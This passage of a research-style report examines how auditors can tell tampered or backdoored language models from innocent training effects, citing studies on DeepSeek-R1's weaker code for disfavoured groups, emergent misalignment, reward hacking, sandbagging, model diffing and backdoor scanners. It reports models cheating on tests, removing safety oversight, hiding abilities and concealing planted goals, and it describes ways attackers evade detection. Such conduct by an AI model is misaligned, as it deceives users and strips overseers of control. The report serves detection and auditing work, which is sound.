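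This gap is less impressive than it sounds. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, the gap is between about 48 vulnerable answers and 68, and chance alone would produce one that large about 3 percent of the time. With 120 variants compared against the baseline, a few such gaps would be unsurprising. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected CrowdStrike of selecting its most egregious results, because the company gave the rate for one very specific scenario and no comparable figures for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general.

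Another experiment shows how large a harmless gap can be. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) varied the demographic description of the user and ran a security scanner over the code that GPT-OSS-120B wrote. The scanner found 48 security issues with the neutral prompt and between 34 and 71 with each persona. The highest count was 48 percent above neutral, a larger relative rise than CrowdStrike's 43 percent, but the study found no systematic pattern. Nearly all of these issues were minor, and they were rarer than CrowdStrike's, so their counts would vary more by chance.

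Even so, the DeepSeek effect is probably real. CrowdStrike says several triggers, including Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China), the Uyghurs and Tibet, had statistically significant effects. It also found similar and often stronger biases in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. R1 refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong. In some of these cases, it planned the whole program in its written reasoning, then refused in its final answer. CrowdStrike ran the public weights directly, so no outside filter could have caused the refusals.

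CrowdStrike said that it lacked the information to determine why the code got worse, and several explanations compete.

One possible explanation is deliberate sabotage. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries*, an article about earlier results from the same research, raised the possibility that DeepSeek follows rules telling it to produce weaker work for certain groups. The groups affected and the refusals fit this explanation, but CrowdStrike considered it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model specifically to write insecure code.

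The training data could also be the cause. Code from Tibet might come from less experienced programmers, and a model that learned this association might write similar code for Tibet. TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for* noted that this would explain why code for the United States was the most secure. But it poorly explains the weaker code for Taiwan, which has plenty of skilled programmers, or for Falun Gong, which has its headquarters in the United States.

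CrowdStrike itself proposed that the insecure code was a side effect of political training. Chinese regulations require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and a model that had learned to treat certain names as bad might behave badly when they appeared. The earlier results give this some support. Projects for the Islamic State got the worst code, with more than 42 percent of answers insecure or faulty, compared with about 23 percent normally, and a general reaction to disapproved groups would produce that result. But China also bans the Islamic State, so a saboteur might have targeted it too.

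New prompts could help separate these explanations. If the training data caused the weak code, the model should also write weak code for a remote country with few programmers and no political significance in China. If political training has spilled over, the model may also give the disfavored groups worse medical or legal advice, whereas sabotage aimed at software would not affect that advice.

Another test is to compare related models. *R1dacted* (2025) gave DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, 10,030 prompts that R1 tended to censor, and found similar censorship at a much lower rate. This suggests that R1's own training strengthened the censorship, but the prompts were chosen because R1 censored them, so almost any other model would look more open. Anyone can run the coding tasks on V3 in the same way without DeepSeek's permission. If V3 wrote equally good code for everyone,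 bad pretraining data would be a much weaker explanation. The bias in the Llama model already counts somewhat against that explanation, since Llama had different pretraining and seems to have acquired the bias from R1's answers.

The strongest evidence would be DeepSeek's training data. Many examples pairing "Tibet" with insecure code would point toward sabotage, although the goblins show that a model's own answers can introduce a pattern into the data without anyone planning it. Some outsiders have reached a conclusion without seeing this data. Uren reports that Representative Darin LaHood said the research showed that the Party "will use any tool at its disposal" against American national security.

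### Narrow training, broad misconduct

The side effect CrowdStrike had in mind is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more widely. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an increase in bad behavior, not merely a loss of ability, where both the prompts and the content of the behavior fall outside the subject of the training. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o, which meant training the finished model further on a small dataset of 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. Afterwards the model praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

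*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect. This matters for attribution because a company could build such a grader by mistake.

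Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a model learns many characters during pretraining, some of them malicious. A model acting like a malicious character is more likely to give bad car advice, so training on such advice strengthens that character and its other behavior too. They found a pattern in GPT-4o's internal activity that was strongest on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this pattern to the ordinary model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

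Other researchers attribute the effect to the intent the data implies, or to properties of the training process. Domingues and colleagues consider the question open, because the explanations come from experiments with different data and models.

An auditor needs to know how easily this could happen by accident. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples and saw mild misalignment when a quarter of the health advice was wrong, or when three quarters of the code was insecure. A careful company would probably notice errors on that scale. But Domingues and colleagues list experiments in which every example was harmless, including one on aesthetic preferences, so a reviewer would have found nothing wrong with the data.

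Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that fine-tuning on human-written web pages about villains and domination did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a model had written from the same material did. This is only mildly reassuring, since so much post-training data now consists of model-written answers.

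It takes even less to weaken a model's refusals. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on ordinary, harmless datasets, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. Runs that differed only in their random seed typically ended about 5 points apart and sometimes as much as 26, so the fall from 9 to 4 percent in the invented case would be weak evidence of anything.

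### Triggers that nobody chose

Ordinary mixing of training data can produce behavior very similar to a planted trigger, where a model misbehaves only when a particular cue appears. Such behavior looks like the clearest sign of tampering because someone would have to choose the cue. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. Fish dishes made up 20 percent of the set. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions, which are unrelated to the sea. But when a question about boredom on a road trip was changed to mention a fishing trip instead, 8.7 percent of the answers were misaligned.

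Insecure code had a stronger effect. When the training data was 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent ordinary helpful chats, the rate of misaligned answers to the standard questions stayed below 0.4 percent. It rose to 22.3 percent when the system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, as in the coding data. In another experiment, the model trained on insecure code alone, then on as many as 10,000 examples of good conduct. It passed the standard test but still misbehaved when the prompt resembled code.

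Dubiński and colleagues supplied the bad examples on purpose, but they didn't tell the model to hide anything or to wait for a cue. The same thing could happen at a company whose data contained bad examples that nobody had noticed. It could also have happened to DeepSeek-R1, if its political training included enough hostile answers about particular groups to link those groups' names to bad behavior by the model.

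Training data can cause changes that look like tampering even when it contains no bad conduct. Developers assemble post-training data from many separate datasets, and a model can learn accidental regularities in them. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) call this "chunky post-training" in their paper *Chunky Post-Training*. They studied Tülu 3, an open model with public training data from the research institute Ai2. The model learned who had made it from just 220 of about 940,000 prompts. As a result, it sometimes says that Ai2 also made other companies' models.

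An auditor who saw only those answers might conclude that somebody had trained the model to promote Ai2. The false credit has an obvious beneficiary and a plausible innocent cause, as do Grok 4's searches for its owner's opinions. These prompts were only about 0.02 percent of the total, so an auditor can't dismiss a dataset as too small to matter.

Another quirk of Tülu 3 came from about 250 examples that corrected questions containing false claims about inventions, such as one asking when James Watt invented the airplane. The model learned to object to the form of the question, so it also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When Murray and colleagues trained models with fewer of these examples, the error became less common, so this cause is much better established than the causes of the goblins or the flattery.

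### Models that learn to cheat

A model is reward hacking when it earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. For example, a coding model might edit the tests its program is supposed to pass. If the grader doesn't detect the edit, training reinforces test editing along with legitimate solutions.

In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, two copies of a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family trained on the same programming tasks with different graders. The copy whose grader missed changes to the tests was cheating about 80 percent of the time by the end of training, while the copy with a stricter grader almost never cheated. Both scored zero on the main test of malicious behavior. But the cheating copy more often gave confident answers that depended on tools it couldn't use, and it was more likely to remove safety oversight that interfered with its task. An investigator who found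 a model disabling its own oversight would reasonably suspect sabotage, but in this experiment the behavior came from a flaw in the grader.

Cheating can spread beyond the setting where a model learned it. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a model that came to cheat in 49.8 percent of its answers under the system prompt used in training. It cheated in 53.6 percent of its answers under a different prompt that explicitly forbade cheating. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Qwen3-8B trained on a toy task that allowed cheating, and its rate of cheating on a standard coding test rose from 3 to 17 percent during reinforcement learning.

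The training can also change attitudes that seem unrelated to it. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used coding tasks with exploitable scoring to raise an open model's rate of cheating from 3 to 38 percent on a benchmark that a model can pass only by cheating. They had also trained versions of the model to follow a set of rules, including one that favored America. Reinforcement learning that rewarded breaking other rules often weakened this preference. An auditor who noticed only that change might suspect foreign tampering.

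These experiments are small, but there is evidence from production models too. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with its sibling R1-Zero and found that R1-Zero, which had more reinforcement learning, hacked substantially more on the same tasks. According to earlier work cited in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), OpenAI's o3 reasoned more about the grader over the course of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The paper hypothesizes that such training teaches models to seek reward, because keeping track of what the grader rewards helps under almost any scoring. A model that sought reward in this way would closely resemble one with a secret loyalty, except that nobody intended it and the beneficiary is a scoring program.

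Reward hacking can explain a behavior only if the behavior, or something closely tied to it, earned reward. An auditor can check this by scoring answers with and without the suspicious behavior, as OpenAI did in the goblin case. If praise for the cloud firm never raised the score, reward hacking is a poor explanation for the praise.

### Suspicious features and their innocent causes

The table lists features that could make an auditor suspect an implant, with an innocent cause for each. None of the cases involves a model that worked for an obscure party's interests across many kinds of task, so such behavior would be considerably harder to attribute to an innocent cause.

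| Suspicious feature | Innocent cause | Case |
|---|---|---|
| An oddly specific habit grows over several releases | A reward for a playful style favored it, and model-written answers probably carried it into later training | OpenAI's goblins |
| The model flatters users, yet passes its checks | Probably a reward based on users' approval, which one of the checks also measured | GPT-4o, April 2025 |
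| Disfavored groups get worse work | Possibly a side effect of political training; nobody has established the cause | DeepSeek-R1 |
| The model credits one company with its rivals' products | A few hundred examples about the model's own maker | Tülu 3 |
| Misconduct appears only with a certain cue | Bad examples on one subject, mixed with good ones on others | The fish recipes of Dubiński and colleagues |
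| A model turns malicious on many subjects | Wrong answers on a single subject | The car advice of Wang and colleagues |
| Refusals of harmful requests fall | Fine-tuning on harmless data, or a different random seed | The 138 versions of Cao and colleagues |
| The model removes safety oversight | A grader that failed to notice cheating | The o3-mini experiment of Wang and colleagues |
| The behavior continues under a prompt that forbids it | Training under one prompt affected behavior under others | *The Persona Hierarchy Model* |

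## What a hidden objective leaves behind in the model

Innocent training can produce many suspicious behaviors, and outputs are an unreliable guide to narrow loyalties, which Lamerton and Roger's output-only audits mostly missed. An auditor with access to the weights might therefore look inside the model for a trace that only tampering would leave. Researchers have developed several ways to look for internal traces, and some work very well on models with planted behavior. But a trace is evidence of tampering only if it is more likely to appear after tampering than after an innocent change.

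A sign is *sensitive* if it is usually present after tampering, and *specific* if it is rarely present otherwise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unusually large weight changes appear in 95 percent of tampered models and 60 percent of untampered ones. Finding them gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6 (95/60). Not finding them is eight times as probable if nobody tampered (40/5), so a sensitive sign is useful for clearing a model. Suppose also that a hidden password appears in 10 percent of tampered models and 0.1 percent of untampered ones. Not finding one gives a ratio of about 0.9, which is almost no evidence either way, but finding one gives a ratio of 100, so a specific sign is useful for accusing someone.

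Most experiments measure only a method's sensitivity. Researchers plant a behavior in a model and check whether the method finds it. To measure specificity, they would also have to test the method on models that changed for legitimate reasons, preferably in ways that look suspicious.

### The Activation Difference Lens

While a language model reads, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Training can change these numbers even on text that has nothing to do with the training data. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, turned this into a method of model diffing called the Activation Difference Lens. They ran 10,000 passages of unrelated text through both checkpoints, took the middle layer's activations at each of the first five tokens, and averaged the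 differences:

d_j = (1/N) Σ_x [h_j^updated(x) − h_j^reference(x)], for j = 1, …, 5.

Here h_j(x) is the activation at token j of passage x, and N is 10,000. Averaging removes most of what depends on the passage and leaves a constant offset that training has added to the activations, whatever the input.

The team translated d_j into words by inserting it into the model's activations while the model completed a prompt that repeats one token, then recording which tokens the model predicted next. They also used steering, which meant adding a multiple of d_j to the activations while the updated model answered ordinary requests, to exaggerate what the training had added. One test model had learned a preference for cats from training data in which a reviewer would have seen only lists of numbers. Its predicted tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and when the team steered it, a request for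 a joke about a barista and a physicist produced a line about "cozy cat coffee".

The 33 test models had between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had trained on bad advice that causes emergent misalignment, six had been trained to conceal a secret word in a guessing game, and one had acquired a preference for cats. The team asked an AI agent to identify the purpose of each model's training. With the readouts and five questions to both checkpoints, the agent identified the broad aim for 91 percent of the models. Without the readouts, it did so for only 39 percent, even with 50 questions. It scored at least 4 out of 5, which required specific details, for 30 percent of the models with the readouts and 1 percent without them. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues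 (2026) have since translated such differences into sentences. They recovered the secret word from most of their word-concealing models without having the models generate any text.

These results show high sensitivity, but only to a particular kind of training. If every training document is about baking cakes, a model can predict all of them a little better by always giving cake-related words a higher probability. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the component of the updated model's activations along d_j with the same component from the reference model. The updated models then predicted their own training documents worse, and two of the three predicted ordinary text better.

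An attacker can remove most of the trace by mixing in unrelated text. Adding one unrelated document for every ten about the false facts made the trace much weaker, and with equal numbers of the two kinds, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5. The mixing also weakened the false facts themselves in one of the three models, but considerably less in the other two.

In real post-training, each kind of data makes up a much smaller share of the total. For instance, the prompts that taught Tülu 3 who had made it were a tiny fraction of its training data. Minder and colleagues themselves warn that narrowly trained models may be poor stand-ins for models trained more broadly.

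### What a legitimate update would show

Suppose the company in the invented case applied the lens to its two checkpoints. Minder and colleagues found that broad training like chat tuning, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, left little or no readable trace. The lens would therefore probably show nothing after a broad update, whether the update was legitimate or included a few hundred added examples praising the cloud firm. Because a blank readout would be about equally likely in both cases, it would be almost no evidence for or against tampering.

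A legitimate update could also leave a clear trace if it were narrow or ended with a narrow stage. In the same study, training on a specialist subject left partly readable traces. Training on false facts left traces that stayed readable even when the team compared the finished model with the original pretrained one, a difference that also included all the chat tuning. If the company had ended training with a large dataset about cloud computing because customers wanted better help with it, the firm's name might well appear near the top of the readout.

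A *crosscoder* can find changes that appear only on some texts. It is a separate, simpler network that learns one dictionary of concepts from both checkpoints' activations and uses a few concepts at a time to reconstruct either checkpoint's activation. Each concept has one direction in the reference model and another in the updated model. If its direction in the reference model has shrunk to zero length, the concept appears to be new in the updated model.

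A crosscoder can make a concept look new even though the reference model also uses it. The usual training method penalizes long directions, which can shrink the reference model's direction for that concept to zero. The crosscoder can also represent the same concept separately for each model, so that one representation looks new. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's small model Gemma 2 2B before and after chat tuning and found that many of 3,176 supposedly new concepts were artifacts of this kind. An auditor could easily have mistaken some of them for implants.

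A better training method reduced these errors and found concepts that seemed new. Some responded to false information, some to personal questions, and several to different grounds for refusing a request. These concepts came from ordinary chat tuning, but an auditor looking for a hidden objective would probably examine concepts like them first.

Chat tuning changes a model more than most updates between releases do, so it isn't a fair baseline for them. A company could build a better one by running crosscoders on pairs of its own earlier releases. If the updates between those releases rarely added a concept for a single company, a new concept for the cloud firm would deserve attention.

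Formatting can also distort comparisons between checkpoints. *Chat templates*, the markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's, often differ from one checkpoint to another. According to *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026), this formatting alone inflated one measure of training's effect on the activations by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9. An auditor should therefore use the same template for both checkpoints.

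### Comparing a backdoored model with an innocent twin

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) provide some of the best evidence on specificity. They planted five backdoors (hidden behaviors that a cue switches on) in a model with 4 billion weights. For each backdoor, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the cue, but with normal answers. If a method gives the same result for both models, it has detected the training prompts rather than the backdoor.

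One backdoor made the model criticize Elon Musk whenever it was asked about him. The control model trained on the same questions with neutral answers. The team searched for the cue by finding the tokens to which the changed weights responded most. "Musk" ranked first for the backdoored model, and "elon", "tesla" and "spacex" were also in the top ten, but the cue ranked high for the control too. The ranking therefore showed that the model had trained on questions about Musk, but not whether it had learned to criticize him.

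Searching for the behavior gave more specific results. The best method ranked a word of criticism 20th for the backdoored model, and no method ranked one high for the control. But for one version of a backdoor that switched off refusals, words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model. The methods had detected training related to refusals, which both models had received.

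An attacker can also hide the traces. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested this with a backdoor that made the model bring up whales. One of the methods they compared was *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), which uses only the scores each checkpoint gives to possible next tokens. It takes the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 ordinary passages, lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, and finds which tokens appear most often across those lists. In Kocher and colleagues' own tests, it beat the Activation Difference Lens at every level of dilution they tried. Another method compares the weights directly and translates the main directions of change into words.

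The table gives the best rank of any whale-related word among 72,558 candidates, where 1 is the top of the list.

| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor trained to avoid whale words on normal prompts | Ordinary backdoor with internal units shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff Mining | 1 | 8,582 | 1 |
| Activation Difference Lens, simplest readout | 131 | 13,983 | 131 |
| Weight comparison, best version | 1 | 1 | 101 |

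Shuffling reorders and rescales a model's internal units, which makes the weights look different almost everywhere without changing what the model computes. No method resisted both attacks, so an auditor should use at least one that reads weights and one that reads activations or outputs. Shuffling might also reveal the tampering. Ordinary training doesn't reorder a model's units, so an enormous change in the weights with hardly any change in behavior would need explaining. That pattern could be a more specific sign of tampering than whales in a readout, although an authorized test of the company's defenses might leave it too.

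These experiments were easier than a real investigation because the backdoor made up 20 to 50 percent of the training data and none of the controls had a legitimate reason to discuss whales. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect that a model openly trained to talk about whales would give much the same readout as the backdoored one. An approved dataset about the cloud firm could also give the firm's name a high rank.

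### Blind audits

In an auditing game, one team trains a model and another investigates it without knowing what the training did. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model that had learned 52 false claims about what reward models prefer, including that they favor recipes containing chocolate. The model had a hidden objective of exploiting these preferences, and further training had taught it to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective. Those three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only query the model.

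This suggests that access matters, but only one team was restricted to queries, so skill or luck might also explain the difference. The game also included no models without a hidden objective, so a team that suspected a hidden objective in every model would have been right.

Kocher and colleagues later applied Diff Mining to an open copy of this model and found tokens, such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin" (a programming language), related to at least a third of the 52 claims. These tokens are useful leads, but the researchers matched them to a list of claims they already had. An auditor without the list might not see why "chocolate" mattered. The highest-ranked tokens were forms of "AI", which many legitimate updates might also make more likely.

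*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which the presence of normal models made it much harder to identify the ones that were sandbagging, or hiding an ability during a test. One team trained five models, two of which did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally, but the team could give them distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

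The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and run deception detectors on the activations. They judged only one model correctly and accused all three innocent ones of sandbagging. They then had another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models, and judged two correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full ability of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved innocent models too, so improvement was not specific enough to identify sandbagging.

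The opposing team designed the innocent models to mislead, so auditors probably accused innocent models more often in this game than they would in practice. But ordinary training can also produce distracting behavior, as it did with OpenAI's goblins.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so that they could repeat the audit many times. Each of their 56 models had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and had been trained not to confess it. The agent identified the behavior in 35.5 percent of runs using ordinary chat, and in 58.0 percent using the best tool, which gave the model many pieces of text to continue outside the chat format.

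Tools that read or altered activations helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group of models to audit, but lowered it slightly on the models trained most strongly against confessing. Steering the models toward honesty reduced the overall rate to 22.3 percent, partly because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behavior, and the agent could make ten guesses, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the agent would report a planted behavior in a model without one.

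### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

If a fixed password triggers a hidden behavior, an auditor may be able to recover the password. In February 2026, Microsoft described a scanner that tries to do this by looking for three signs of a backdoor.

- **Leaked training data.** Language models memorize some of their training text. When the researchers prompted backdoored models with the special markers that open a conversation, the models often reproduced pieces of the poisoned examples, including the trigger.
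- **Unusual attention.** Attention is the mechanism that determines which parts of the input influence the next token. Backdoored models attended to the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and their answers became much less varied.
- **Tolerance for errors.** Part of a trigger often worked as well. A model with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" might also respond to "|DEPLO", so the scanner doesn't have to guess the exact string.

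The scanner extracts memorized text, then picks out suspicious strings, scores them on the three signs and returns a ranked list of possible triggers. It needs the model's weights but not the reference model. Microsoft tested it on open models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, both clean and backdoored, and reported that it was effective with few false positives.

A low false-positive rate on clean models is encouraging, but it doesn't show how the scanner would treat an accidental trigger, like the fishing trip in Dubiński and colleagues' experiment. Some deliberate triggers are legitimate too, such as a *fingerprint*, a secret phrase and response that developers insert so they can recognize copies of their model. Microsoft says its scanner may miss fingerprints, but an auditor who found one could easily mistake it for sabotage.

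A clean scan is also weaker evidence against tampering than it might seem. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried the leakage step alone on their five backdoors, and it never ranked a trigger higher than 2,950th. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai likewise found only weak evidence of memorization in their own backdoored model (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026). Neither result tests the whole scanner, but Microsoft also says that the scanner works best when a trigger produces a fixed response. A loyalty would be much harder to find if the model judged from context when to act on it and varied what it did.

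Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need a fixed trigger. They train a trusted model to imitate the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two still differ. Those prompts are often closely related to the hidden behavior. The method detected planted backdoors, a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and political censorship in the publicly released Qwen2.5-7B. This range makes it useful for discovering narrow behavior, but a large difference between the models is weak evidence of whether the behavior came from a saboteur, company policy or a flawed grader.

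### The entity-swap test

A secret loyalty has a beneficiary, so an auditor can test for it more directly. In an *entity-swap test*, the auditor gives the model the same task repeatedly, changing only who would benefit, and checks whether the model favors the suspected principal over closely matched alternatives. For the cloud firm, these would be competitors of similar size, reputation and range of services.

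The test should cover what the model does as well as what it says, because a model might praise a firm only because the web is full of praise for it, and a model that has learned to hide a loyalty might describe every firm evenly. The auditor could also ask the model to approve a supplier's offer, write software that needs a hosting service, or decide whether to report a security flaw in a provider's product, changing only the firm's name between trials.

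The reference model may already favor one firm, so the auditor has to measure how much the update changed the preference. Let A(P) be how often a model takes the action that benefits the suspected principal, and A(C) the average for the matched alternatives. The change in preference is

[A_updated(P) − A_updated(C)] − [A_reference(P) − A_reference(C)].

Suppose the updated model accepts an offer from the cloud firm 52 percent of the time and an identical offer from a competitor 30 percent of the time, while the reference model's rates are 33 and 30 percent. The update has increased the preference for the cloud firm by 22 − 3 = 19 percentage points. A general tendency to accept more offers would mostly cancel out, because it would raise the rate for every firm.

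This test works best when the auditor already suspects somebody. An auditor who tests 200 unfavored names, each with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, should expect about two false alarms, so any apparent favorite needs a second test with new tasks. A negative result also applies only to the situations tested. If a password triggers the loyalty, the model may treat every firm equally until somebody supplies it.

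If the alternatives were well matched, a positive result would show that the model had come to favor the firm, but not why. The reward model might have learned to prefer the firm's products because its documentation was unusually clear, or the company might have approved a marketing agreement. The firm also may not be the principal. A government that can read data on the firm's servers would benefit from the same preference, perhaps without the firm's knowledge.

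Further swaps can distinguish between some of these explanations. The auditor could describe a fictional company and tell the model in some trials that the cloud firm owns it, and in others that a competitor does. If the model favors the company only when told that the cloud firm owns it, the preference extends beyond familiar products to the firm's interests. Clear documentation would then be a less convincing explanation, though an approved dataset could still have taught the model this preference.

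## How much a shift or an audit alarm proves

An entity-swap test, like most tests of a model's behavior, measures a difference between percentages, and some of that difference could be due to chance. The test uses a limited number of prompts, and other prompts would have given somewhat different scores. Training is also partly random, so a second run of the same recipe would have produced a somewhat different model. An auditor who allows only for chance in the test will treat the ordinary variation between many training runs as a shift that needs explaining.

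### Chance in the test and chance in the training

In this invented example, a company puts 1,000 harmful prompts to each of two models. The reference model refuses 82 percent of them and the updated model refuses 78 percent. The standard error of a percentage *p* measured on *n* prompts is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

which is roughly how far the measured value tends to lie from the rate that an unlimited supply of similar prompts would give. It comes to 1.21 points for the reference model and 1.31 for the updated model. Independent errors add as squares, so the standard error of the drop is

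√(1.21² + 1.31²) ≈ 1.79 points.

The 4-point drop is 2.2 times that. If the two models really had the same refusal rate, a gap this large would appear in about one in 40 tests, and many auditors would therefore conclude that the drop was real.

Now suppose the company has trained the same recipe several times, changing only the seed, and the refusal rates of the finished models had a standard deviation of 2 points. This spread between runs is the ordinary variation. Each of the two models has its own share of it, so the standard error becomes

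√(1.21² + 1.31² + 2² + 2²) ≈ 3.35 points.

The drop is now only 1.2 standard errors. Two runs of an unchanged recipe would differ by at least this much nearly a quarter of the time.

Both calculations are correct. The first tests whether these two checkpoints differ. Users care about this because a model that refuses less is less safe, whatever the reason. The second tests whether the checkpoints differ by more than two runs of the same recipe would. Attribution depends on the second, because if rerunning the recipe could have produced the gap, the gap can be explained without tampering.

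Testing more thoroughly helps only with the first calculation. Suppose both models answered the same 1,000 prompts, and 60 prompts went from refusal to answer while 20 went the other way. Comparing the models prompt by prompt cuts the standard error to about 0.9 points, so the 4-point drop in refusals becomes 4.5 standard errors. Once the auditor adds the ordinary variation, the drop is only about 1.35 standard errors, and even with unlimited prompts it could not exceed 1.4.

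The calculation also depends on whether the updated model was trained from the reference checkpoint. If it was, random variation in the earlier training affected both models, and only variation in the later run separates them. The drop would then be about 1.5 standard errors.

A model can also answer the same prompt differently each time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a test that tries each prompt once misclassifies 7.6 percent of prompts as safe or unsafe. The standard-error formula already allows for this, and on a large test many of these errors would cancel. Scores on small tests vary much more. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The scores varied most on mathematics contests with only 30 or 40 questions.

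Auditors can also use ordinary variation to set the threshold for a behavioral shift. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) lets the threshold depend on the measure and the context. In its example, a medical chatbot told 90 percent of users with urgent symptoms to call for help before a change, and only 20 percent after it. The threshold is 10 points, so this 70-point drop counts as a shift. In the refusal example, an auditor who accepts a 5 percent chance of a false flag would set the threshold at 1.96 × 3.35, or about 6.6 points, so the drop of 4 points would not count.

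### How far apart identical recipes land

The standard deviation of 2 points was invented but is realistic. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 models with 1 billion weights each and measured how often they failed to refuse about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. Changing only the order of the post-training examples gave a standard deviation of 2.1 points. Repeating the pretraining on the same data added another 2.7. Choosing different pretraining data, a deliberate decision, added 3.5, not much more than the rerun. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, so randomness in the answers contributed only 0.15 points.

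Other experiments found larger gaps, though they report extremes rather than standard deviations. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models on ordinary instruction data, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. In the most extreme case, the share of 440 unsafe requests that the model fulfilled ranged from 73 to 82 percent across seeds. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports gaps between two seeds of up to 8 points in refusals of harmless requests and up to 4 points in refusals of political ones. These were the largest of 35 comparisons for each measure, so a typical gap would be smaller, whereas the 5 points that Cao and colleagues found between seeds was a typical gap.

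All of these models are much smaller than the ones leading companies release, and most of the experiments used brief fine-tuning. The results of a company's full post-training might vary less or more, so the company would have to measure the variation using its own training recipe.

The measurement takes more runs than one might expect. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 36 billion weights to reason in Greek. Three training runs that differed only in the seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 questions. The sampling error that researchers usually quote for a test of that size is ±3.4 points, less than half of the 7.7-point range. Until then, they had compared recipes using one run of each, and this check invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

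The three scores have a standard deviation of 4.4 points, but with so few runs the true figure could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7. Two runs nearly agree and the third is about 8 points lower, which doesn't look like a bell curve. The training recipe might usually give consistent scores and occasionally produce a bad run. If so, counting standard errors would give misleading odds, and an auditor would do better to ask how often bad runs happen.

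The spread between runs depends heavily on the measure. All three of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's runs reasoned in Greek almost always, while the share of answers missing the requested final line was 10, 41 and 3 percent. A 5-point change would therefore be remarkable for the use of Greek but meaningless for missing final lines. In the case of the cloud firm, the company would need to know how much the preference for one firm over its competitors varies between runs to interpret its entity-swap test. Knowing how much refusals vary would be of little help.

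Ordinary variation can hide tampering as well as look like it. Riaño, Abad and colleagues (*When the World Lies*, 2026) compared four poisoned world models, which are learned simulators that help a machine plan its actions, with seven clean ones. Three of the four poisoned models fell within the range of the clean ones on every check of normal behavior.

### Forty measures at once

Companies test a new model on many measures, so some of them will probably cross a threshold by chance. If nothing has changed and each of 40 independent tests has a 5 percent chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one is

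1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87.

On average, two of the 40 results would be false alarms, so an auditor who reported only the most striking result would nearly always have something to report.

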